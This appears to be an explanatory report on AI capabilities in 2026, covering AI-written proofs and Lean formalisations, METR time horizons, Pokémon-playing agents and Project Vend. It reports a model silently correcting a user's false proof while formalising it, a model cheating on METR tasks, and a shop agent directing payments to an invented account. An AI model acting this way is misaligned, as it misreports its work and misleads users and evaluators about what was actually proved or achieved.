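OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof both as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two contain different arguments, so checking one does not check the other.

In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the argument the user submitted was still wrong.

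The Navier–Stokes paper differs from the corresponding Lean code in subtler ways. One lemma bounds the size of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. The Lean proof also sums a different series. Another estimate, for the effect of pressure, differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The researchers also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, a task they show to be harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, though, and people can still compare one paper with its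 code, as the researchers did. For now, the Lean proof gives good reason to believe the theorem, but the intermediate results in the paper need ordinary peer review.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised not to rush its review. Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim one. Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, in a paper of 79 pages which argues that a fluid can blow up even when nothing pushes on it from outside. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so other mathematicians could not fully check the argument.

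### OpenAI's other results

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model. About 45% came with some Lean code, which may cover only part of a paper's argument. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically applied the further tests to that code. OpenAI has retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. There is no indication that experts have read all of these papers, so the true error rate may be higher.

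On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's proofs for two of them, an extension of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry to any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third was half of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, used by physicists to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, but not the other half of the problem, a proof that it predicts no massless particles.

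A committee of five outside physicists accepted that claim on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code of about a million lines matched the actual problem, and they published the code. Checking this match takes judgement, because *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists its own Yang–Mills statement as incomplete and not a valid target. They did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim to understand fully.

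### What mathematicians find lacking

By autumn 2026 few specialists doubted that models could prove hard theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They worry that formalising everything in a hurry could do lasting damage to the subject.

The main complaint is that the proofs explain very little. As with R1-Zero, the mathematics is much better than the explanation of it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, says the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting. Alpöge has said his Riemann code is "full of garbage" and his summary of the parts Claude worked out might make no sense.

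Some of this may be due to haste. OpenAI published its proof three days after the agents found it, and Alpöge says he should have tidied his code first. A developer might get better proofs by rewarding readability, but readability is harder to train than correctness because no program can check whether a reader has understood.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this takes away from the achievement. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, arguing that the proof gives mathematicians something to start work on. Both positions are compatible with the theorem being true, and Calegari seems right if the question is only about competence at proving. But most mathematicians wanted the proof explained, which is a separate task, because almost nobody had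 doubted the Riemann hypothesis.

A second possible weakness is dependence on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable start on the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, says Navier–Stokes was also the Millennium problem that mathematicians expected to be solved next. These remarks suggest that models are strongest where people have left a promising but exhausting programme unfinished. Experts have not yet worked out which ideas in the Riemann proof are new, so it is too early to say whether it fits this description.

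### Ceiling, floor and breadth in mathematics

The best models have clearly improved at mathematics. In 2024 GPT-4o got most AIME problems wrong, and within about two years models had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

The same results provide little evidence of the models' minimum competence, because they are successes picked from a very large number of attempts. When a checker such as Lean can reject bad proofs, a system may fail thousands of times and still deliver a correct one. o1 could not pick out the correct programs among its own attempts in this way. Someone who asks a model one question and gets one answer has no such filter, and the same models still make elementary mistakes.

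The results now cover more of mathematics, from number theory and geometry to fluid equations and the theory of algorithms, but every task was to prove or disprove a precise statement. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so a doctor who gets a surprising answer from the same model still has to judge it another way.

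## How long a task can reasoning models carry through?

The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result took about 88 hours, but thousands of them worked at once and OpenAI's staff passed ideas between them, so this is poor evidence of how long a task a single agent can finish alone. METR has been estimating the length of task a single agent can finish since 2025, mostly for software work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

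METR takes the length of a task to be the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays people with about five years' experience, on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
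2. An agent, which is a model in a harness, attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
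4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ has to be 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller b gives a flatter curve and puts the two horizons further apart.

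The suite needs both very easy and very hard tasks to fix the ends of the curve. The original version combined 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds with research-engineering problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. By January 2026, METR had 228 tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's day.

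### From minutes to days

The 50% horizon has grown enormously since GPT-4:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
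| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure well |

The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the later figures in those five rows are probably somewhat high. For Opus 4.6, the table gives the corrected figure from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), down from about 14.5 hours. METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that the suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

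The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The rate also depends on the tasks used. With the older, smaller suite, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days rather than 89.

Measurements of the newest models are very uncertain. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence to determine the upper end of its curve. He quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that the organisation meant it literally when it called the result "extremely noisy". Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Earlier results also relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours,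 the range that separated the leading models of 2025. Those tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, even unintentionally.

The overall rise is clear despite these uncertainties, since the top of GPT-4's interval is about seven minutes and the bottom of GPT-5's is nearly two hours. Small differences are harder to interpret. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 mostly overlap, so the table is weak evidence that one was better than the other. Estimates for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depended on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

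### Why long tasks are hard

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies to the steps of a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of making no mistakes is 50% after 69 steps, 37% after 100 and 25% after 138. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles the number of steps it can take before that chance drops to 50%, from 69 to about 138. Cutting errors tenfold lets it take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of making no mistakes, although a user watching single steps would hardly notice the change from 99% to 99.9%.

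This may be why horizons grew so fast. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled more with stringing the steps together. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic, real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so their success depends on how often they make mistakes they fail to repair.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that a constant failure rate could explain METR's results. Suppose that for every minute a person would need, the agent has the same small chance of going irrecoverably wrong. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, much as a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

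P = 2^(−t/h)

The formula has no b to adjust, so the 50% horizon, h, determines all the others. An 80% chance of success requires t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should always be roughly a third of the 50% horizon.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the half-life formula

METR first measured Opus 4.5 in late 2025, on the older suite, and put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. For that horizon, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

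A logistic curve that passes through both measured points has a b of about 0.58, which is quite flat. It differs from the half-life curve at both ends:

| Task length for a person | Success predicted by the half-life formula | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

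The agent failed about three times as often on 27-minute tasks as a constant failure rate would predict, but less often than predicted on very long tasks. Someone who knew only the headline figure of nearly five hours would therefore overestimate how well it does on half-hour tasks.

Some of the mismatch could be noise. The interval around the 289 minutes ran from 110 to 1,268, and if the true value were 110, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. The regularization mistake may also have contributed, since this kind of penalty usually flattens a curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. But even if the 50% horizon was a fifth too high, the prediction would still be about 74 minutes.

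Results for GPT-5 are harder to reconcile with the formula. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. Its measured horizon at the time was 137 minutes, so a constant failure rate would make each of these tasks roughly a coin toss. Six coin tosses all come out the same way only about 3% of the time, but GPT-5's six attempts did so on about two thirds of the tasks.

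Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard for a model. If two jobs each take a person two hours, the same agent can complete one routinely and have almost no chance at the other. Such a mixture would also produce a flat curve, because the agent would fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. Ord's idea may still hold within a single task, with each task having its own failure rate, but then nobody can calculate an agent's reliability from its 50% horizon alone.

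This is partly good news for users. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, it would complete a given task eight times in a row about 0.4% of the time. If it is instead certain to succeed on a third of the tasks, the average across all tasks is about a third. Users still need to know whether a task is in that third, and they can't tell from its length.

The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so nearly all of its measured progress was on longer tasks. That pattern did not last, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the whole series.

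Neither horizon shows how long a task a model can complete reliably, since even at the 80% horizon it fails one task in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. For Opus 4.5, extending the half-life formula to 99% gives about four minutes, while extending the logistic curve gives about seven seconds. The difference shows how uncertain the 99% horizon is, and neither figure should be taken as an estimate of what the model can do.

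### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the best models had become too capable for the suite to measure well. METR released a harder suite on 20 November, along with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended work.

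The rapid growth continued on tasks with a checkable result. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate, about 110 days per doubling, falls between the two faster rates METR had found in January. At this length, even the human baseline becomes difficult to measure, because timing several experts on one task means paying each of them for a week.

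METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and matter for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

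These tasks are unlike anything in the original suite. A program can test software by running it, but it cannot test whether an evaluation design would teach researchers anything. A poor design can have all the expected parts, including a plausible aim, a scoring rule and a list of tasks. Judging it takes someone who knows what has already been tried and what the results would be useful for. When the task is to score a philosophical argument, the model has to judge whether the argument is good or merely reads well.

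Models have made some progress even on hard-to-check tasks. METR rates evaluation designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently reach that bar and still not be one METR's staff would use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human scores are slow to collect and lack a natural scale like the hours used for the time horizon.

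Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist soon to become a professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Two kinds of task are too few to show how far models lag in judgement generally, but the results do show that a model's week-long horizon on checkable work does not extend to every part of a researcher's job.

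### Horizons inside AI companies

Figures from OpenAI's own research staff support this. *Research acceleration* (2026), an update the company published in November, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both are large gains for seven months. But the October rates imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week for the best models on METR's tasks.

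Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam argues from these figures, and similar ones from Google, that charts of time horizons badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates that forecasts derived from METR's data overstate the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

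Part of that gap comes from measuring people differently. METR times newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. If experts are ten times faster, a gap of three or four times remains. His comparison also uses horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so some of the error may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements.

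The rest probably comes from the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the ways METR's own researchers said the tasks differ from real work. Every task in the original suite had a result that a program could score, and none involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers goes too far, since the same models have also improved quickly on OpenAI's real tasks. But Witkin is right that a horizon shouldn't be read as a number of working hours, and METR says so too. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

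### Two game clones

An experiment by one METR researcher gives an idea of what automatic scoring can miss. In March 2026 he wanted a task clearly too hard for current models, so he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two popular card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text-only programs. He simplified both, keeping only one starting character or deck and leaving out features such as saved games, but still guessed that an experienced engineer would need a few months.

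According to a METR note (2026), the model produced mostly playable versions of Slay the Spire and Balatro. The Slay the Spire run cost about $20. The Balatro run, a second attempt with clearer interface instructions, cost about $6. The researcher played each version for around two hours and found the core of both games recognisable. He estimated that work of this quality would have taken him two to eight weeks.

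He also found many faults. In Slay the Spire, some monsters behaved wrongly, the map was hard to follow and many events were missing. In Balatro, one upgrade should guarantee a single copy of the player's most-used card in a pack, but it filled the whole pack with that card. When he asked for the complete games, the first attempts were much worse, and the interface made Balatro unplayable.

In July he examined the Slay the Spire clone more closely and found further moderately serious problems, most of which would take a long time, close reading or an experienced player to notice. This matched his impression that models' work often looks good at first but "worse and worse upon deeper examination". He thought first impressions were usually more reliable for people's work.

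One person judged a small number of programs without a fixed scoring scheme, and METR marks such notes as unpolished. Still, the clone clearly shows a gap between fluency and competence outside prose. It had the right screens, cards and vocabulary, but two hours of play were not enough to find everything wrong with it. Someone who commissions weeks of work from an agent may need to spend much of the time saved checking the result.

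## What did the public Pokémon runs show?

METR's researcher had to play the card-game clones for hours to find their faults. Since early 2025, several developers have streamed language models playing Pokémon on Twitch, where viewers can watch the models make mistakes live.

In the Pokémon games for Nintendo's Game Boy, the player explores towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures and trains them to fight. To finish Pokémon Red or the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, the player has to win badges from eight gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road and beat a final group of opponents called the Elite Four. Children manage this in a few dozen hours. The games don't require quick reactions, but the player has to remember where things are and what still needs doing.

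### How a model plays

The harness sends the model a screenshot, often with data from the game's memory such as the character's coordinates. The model writes a short passage describing the screen and its plan, then chooses one or more buttons. The harness presses them and takes another screenshot. Each round is usually called a step. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* explains that the model receives nothing between screenshots, so it never sees its character walk or bump into a tree.

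A full game produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness replaces older history with summaries, and the model keeps notes to read later. Because the model has no other memory of the run, one wrong note can mislead it for days.

David Hershey of Anthropic began working on Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024 and returned to it with each major model. Early on, it was an achievement for Claude to leave the character's house and find Professor Oak, who gives the player a first Pokémon. Hershey let the model read some of the game's memory because it often misread the pixel art.

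### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played on the public stream in early 2025, could spend days in an early maze called Viridian Forest. One of its better runs ended because it did not recognise it had to talk to a character named Bill. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game. Four later Claude models reached the sticking points faster but got no further.

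Claude Opus 4.5 got past them in late 2025. After about 29,000 steps it reached Silph Co., a multi-floor office building, and spent just over 50,000 more there. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless. When it noticed the card at all, it often mistook it for a person. It picked the card up on a visit much like the others. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 could not work out which switch did what and kept writing mistakes into its notes. It then reached Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and was still there when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Hershey restarted the game.

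Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5. It then spent months on the boulder puzzles. It solved the first by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for that.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the floor switches, but on one puzzle it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though it had the switch's position in its notes.

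Hershey had also changed the harness. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on part of the screen, save images and press more buttons per step. But he had earlier removed a second copy of Claude that criticised the first, along with some hints about the graphics. Some viewers also thought Opus 4.7 was lucky to have no Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that earlier models had used to leave caves when stuck, which reset the puzzles. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have done under the same conditions. The large drop in steps between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is better evidence of progress than the final success, which depended on getting past one last obstacle.

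### Why the models got stuck

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with memory was clearest in a cave called Mt. Moon. Unable to find the exit, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, the game's equivalent of a hospital. It then assumed it had crossed the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon.

Opus 4.5 was slow to detect when it was making no progress. It spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym whose entrance was behind a small tree that one of its Pokémon could cut down. It associated cutting with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. After more than 13,000 steps elsewhere, it came back and found the tree almost immediately.

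The same model planned badly in the Safari Zone, a park with two items the player needs. It collected one but walked past the other, a set of gold teeth that the player trades for the ability to push boulders, even though it had mentioned the teeth earlier. It had to go back for them much later, but the trip was quick because its notes on the route were good.

People who watched the runs disagree about why the models missed the switches in Victory Road. According to one account, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches, and Opus 4.7 won largely because it could. Another viewer blames mainly poor reasoning, made worse by poor visual memory, and points out that Opus 4.6 often remarked on the odd-looking tile and then dismissed it as an item or a decoration. A child who had never seen a switch would probably have tried the only unusual tile first. Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked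 like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

For Opus 4.6, the second account seems closer to the truth, because the model could hardly have described the tile repeatedly without detecting it. But it may have detected the tile only some of the time, and Opus 4.7 improved in more than vision. Telling Opus 4.6 which tile was the switch would have helped show which account was right, but it would also have spoiled the run.

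Other models had different weaknesses. Karten and colleagues found that GPT models could stick to a poor plan for hours or days, while Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals. Claude models tended to follow a false belief for a long time once it had entered their notes or history.

### Gemini, GPT-5 and their harnesses

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, ran the stream. The first run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, which also describes Gemini making questionable choices when its team was close to defeat. A second run took about 406 hours.

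Gemini had much more help than Claude. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the harness added data from the game's memory to each screenshot. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same material, criticised the play and pointed out hallucinations. Another copy had instructions for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the same kind of puzzle that later held up Opus 4.6 for months. The Decoder article *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* also describes a text map of where the character had been and a copy of Gemini that planned routes.

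These aids made up for particular weaknesses. According to the report, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on tests with real-world images but struggled with the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) noted that neither model read the screen well, so Gemini's extra labels and text map gave it a considerable advantage.

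Zhang also adjusted the harness during the first run. On the stream's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he said that his changes improved the model's general reasoning and were not a walkthrough, and he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Google reported that different Gemini models performed very differently in the same harness, so the model still mattered a great deal. Later Gemini models finished the game with progressively less help. By about March 2026, one had finished it with a harness roughly as simple as Claude's, although the model could write programs to plan its routes.

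OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025, while the earlier o3 had needed 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. These steps are almost certainly decisions by the model, each of which can move the character several squares, although the article describes them as the character's footsteps. Gemini's first run took about 106,500 steps, but that count isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's because the two models received different information and could do different amounts in one step.

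Karten and colleagues compared the three harnesses as they were in mid-2025:

| Stream | Information added to the screenshot | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Path-finder | Summaries and notes in files |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, state of the team, money, tile colours | Button presses, a map the model builds itself | Goal list and notepad |
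| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, types of tile, where the character can walk | Path-finding agent, code, tools the model writes | Notepad and marked map |

They describe all three as having no way for the model to judge its own decisions. That does not match Google's account of the critic in Gemini's harness, perhaps because the harnesses changed so often.

### Testing models in the same harness

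Karten and colleagues argue that these runs can't be compared scientifically. The developers used different games, gave their models different information and counted steps, actions or turns without a shared definition. The streams also paused the game while the model was thinking, so slow models were not at a disadvantage. When a run succeeded, nobody could tell how much was due to the model and how much to the engineer.

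Their alternative is a standard test on Pokémon Emerald, a later game, which runs from the start of the game to the first gym badge. The game keeps running while the model thinks. An average human player reached the badge in 1 hour and 22 minutes, and an expert reached it in 18 minutes.

Leading models without a harness completed almost none of it. They wandered about, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. With the researchers' own harness, which supplied a map, path-finding, memory and a critic, Gemini 3 Flash finished in an average of about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The same kinds of models did much worse with popular coding harnesses, often losing track of their progress in the game.

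In an open competition, six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the badge. The fastest team, which took 40 minutes, had a language model break up the task and write scripts for the parts, then used the scripts to train a small specialised network. The best entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour and 29 minutes, only slightly longer than the average person. Even here, the ranking depended on the measure, since the entry that used the fewest steps came fifth by time.

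### Claude Fable 5 and FireRed

Three months after that paper, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had used only screenshots to finish Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red with more detailed graphics. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or other data from the game. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. It published a sped-up video but not the harness, and its announcement didn't include the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

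OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is mainly about how a harness affects scores on a puzzle test, but it also says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed on a public stream using vision alone.

Qingze Hu, an independent developer, tried to reproduce the start of Anthropic's run and describes the attempt in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026). Hu wrote a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, it gave Fable 5 a screenshot and the model's own notes, and allowed it only to press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its recent history and the harness discarded the original. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game.

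Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The model had three Pokémon and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the run ended at 2,000 turns. Hu published the code, the logs and every frame the model received.

This run is good evidence that Fable 5 can play the opening of FireRed with very little help. Hu goes further and says that finishing the game depends on budget, not capability. One badge is too little evidence for that, because Opus 4.6 got through most of Red quickly and then spent months on the boulders.

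A single run also doesn't give a reliable estimate of speed or cost. With the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run on Emerald took more than three times as long as its fastest. Hu says the FireRed figures are a single sample and could vary a lot.

If Anthropic's account of its full playthrough is right, Fable 5 can finish the game, but the playthrough doesn't show how often. Anthropic has not said how many attempts it made, and a model that finishes only one attempt in ten would have a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Measuring how reliably Fable 5 finishes would take repeated runs, with the failures reported too.

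### Playing from memory

A single run can show that a model is using knowledge from its training. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would choose a Pokémon called Charmander and that it would need to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The screen was in Chinese, but the model used the official English names for towns and characters in its notes and reasoning, including "Viridian" 304 times.

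Hu's instructions told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. It more or less followed them by checking its expectations against the screen, but those expectations were still right. Hu concludes that the model got the route from memory and used its vision for the details. Fable 5 could see well enough to navigate without a map, but it did not have to discover what the game required.

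However, recall cannot explain most of the progress between Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which to fight them, and it still failed for months. Later models used similar knowledge much better. Still, because models can recall facts about Red, it is risky to assume that a model that finishes it could finish a game it has never read about.

Hu tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. Restarts sent Fable 5 back to the beginning three times, and in 763 turns it never got past the first road. Hu suggests that the model's recall of Crystal was less detailed. That is possible, but a single interrupted session is weak evidence, and Crystal is also famous.

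Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GameBoyWorlds* that leading models scored almost perfectly on tests of knowledge about games such as Pokémon Red, but below 30% on questions about how to progress through two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions and little documentation. The researchers then had an agent play both games. It had a memory for text and images, several levels of planning and a way to revise its plans, but it didn't obtain its first Pokémon in either game. In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 had obtained its first Pokémon by turn 78.

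The two agents used different harnesses, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The group also tested screen-reading and control separately, using 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best model they tried, completed 49.3%. Its failures often came from misjudging where things were on the screen or pressing a button at the wrong moment. Such mistakes would hold an agent back even if it had a walkthrough. Running Fable 5 through the fan-made games in Hu's harness would be a fairer test of how much it depends on what it learned about Red in training.

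## What happened when models ran shops?

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Unlike the characters in Pokémon Red, who say the same lines to every player, shop customers have their own aims, often at the shop's expense. A bad decision also may not show up in the accounts for weeks.

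### Project Vend's first phase

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that spent days in Viridian Forest, ran it under the nickname Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also use email to order stock and ask for physical help. The emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

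Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and more orders followed. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

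Employees also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

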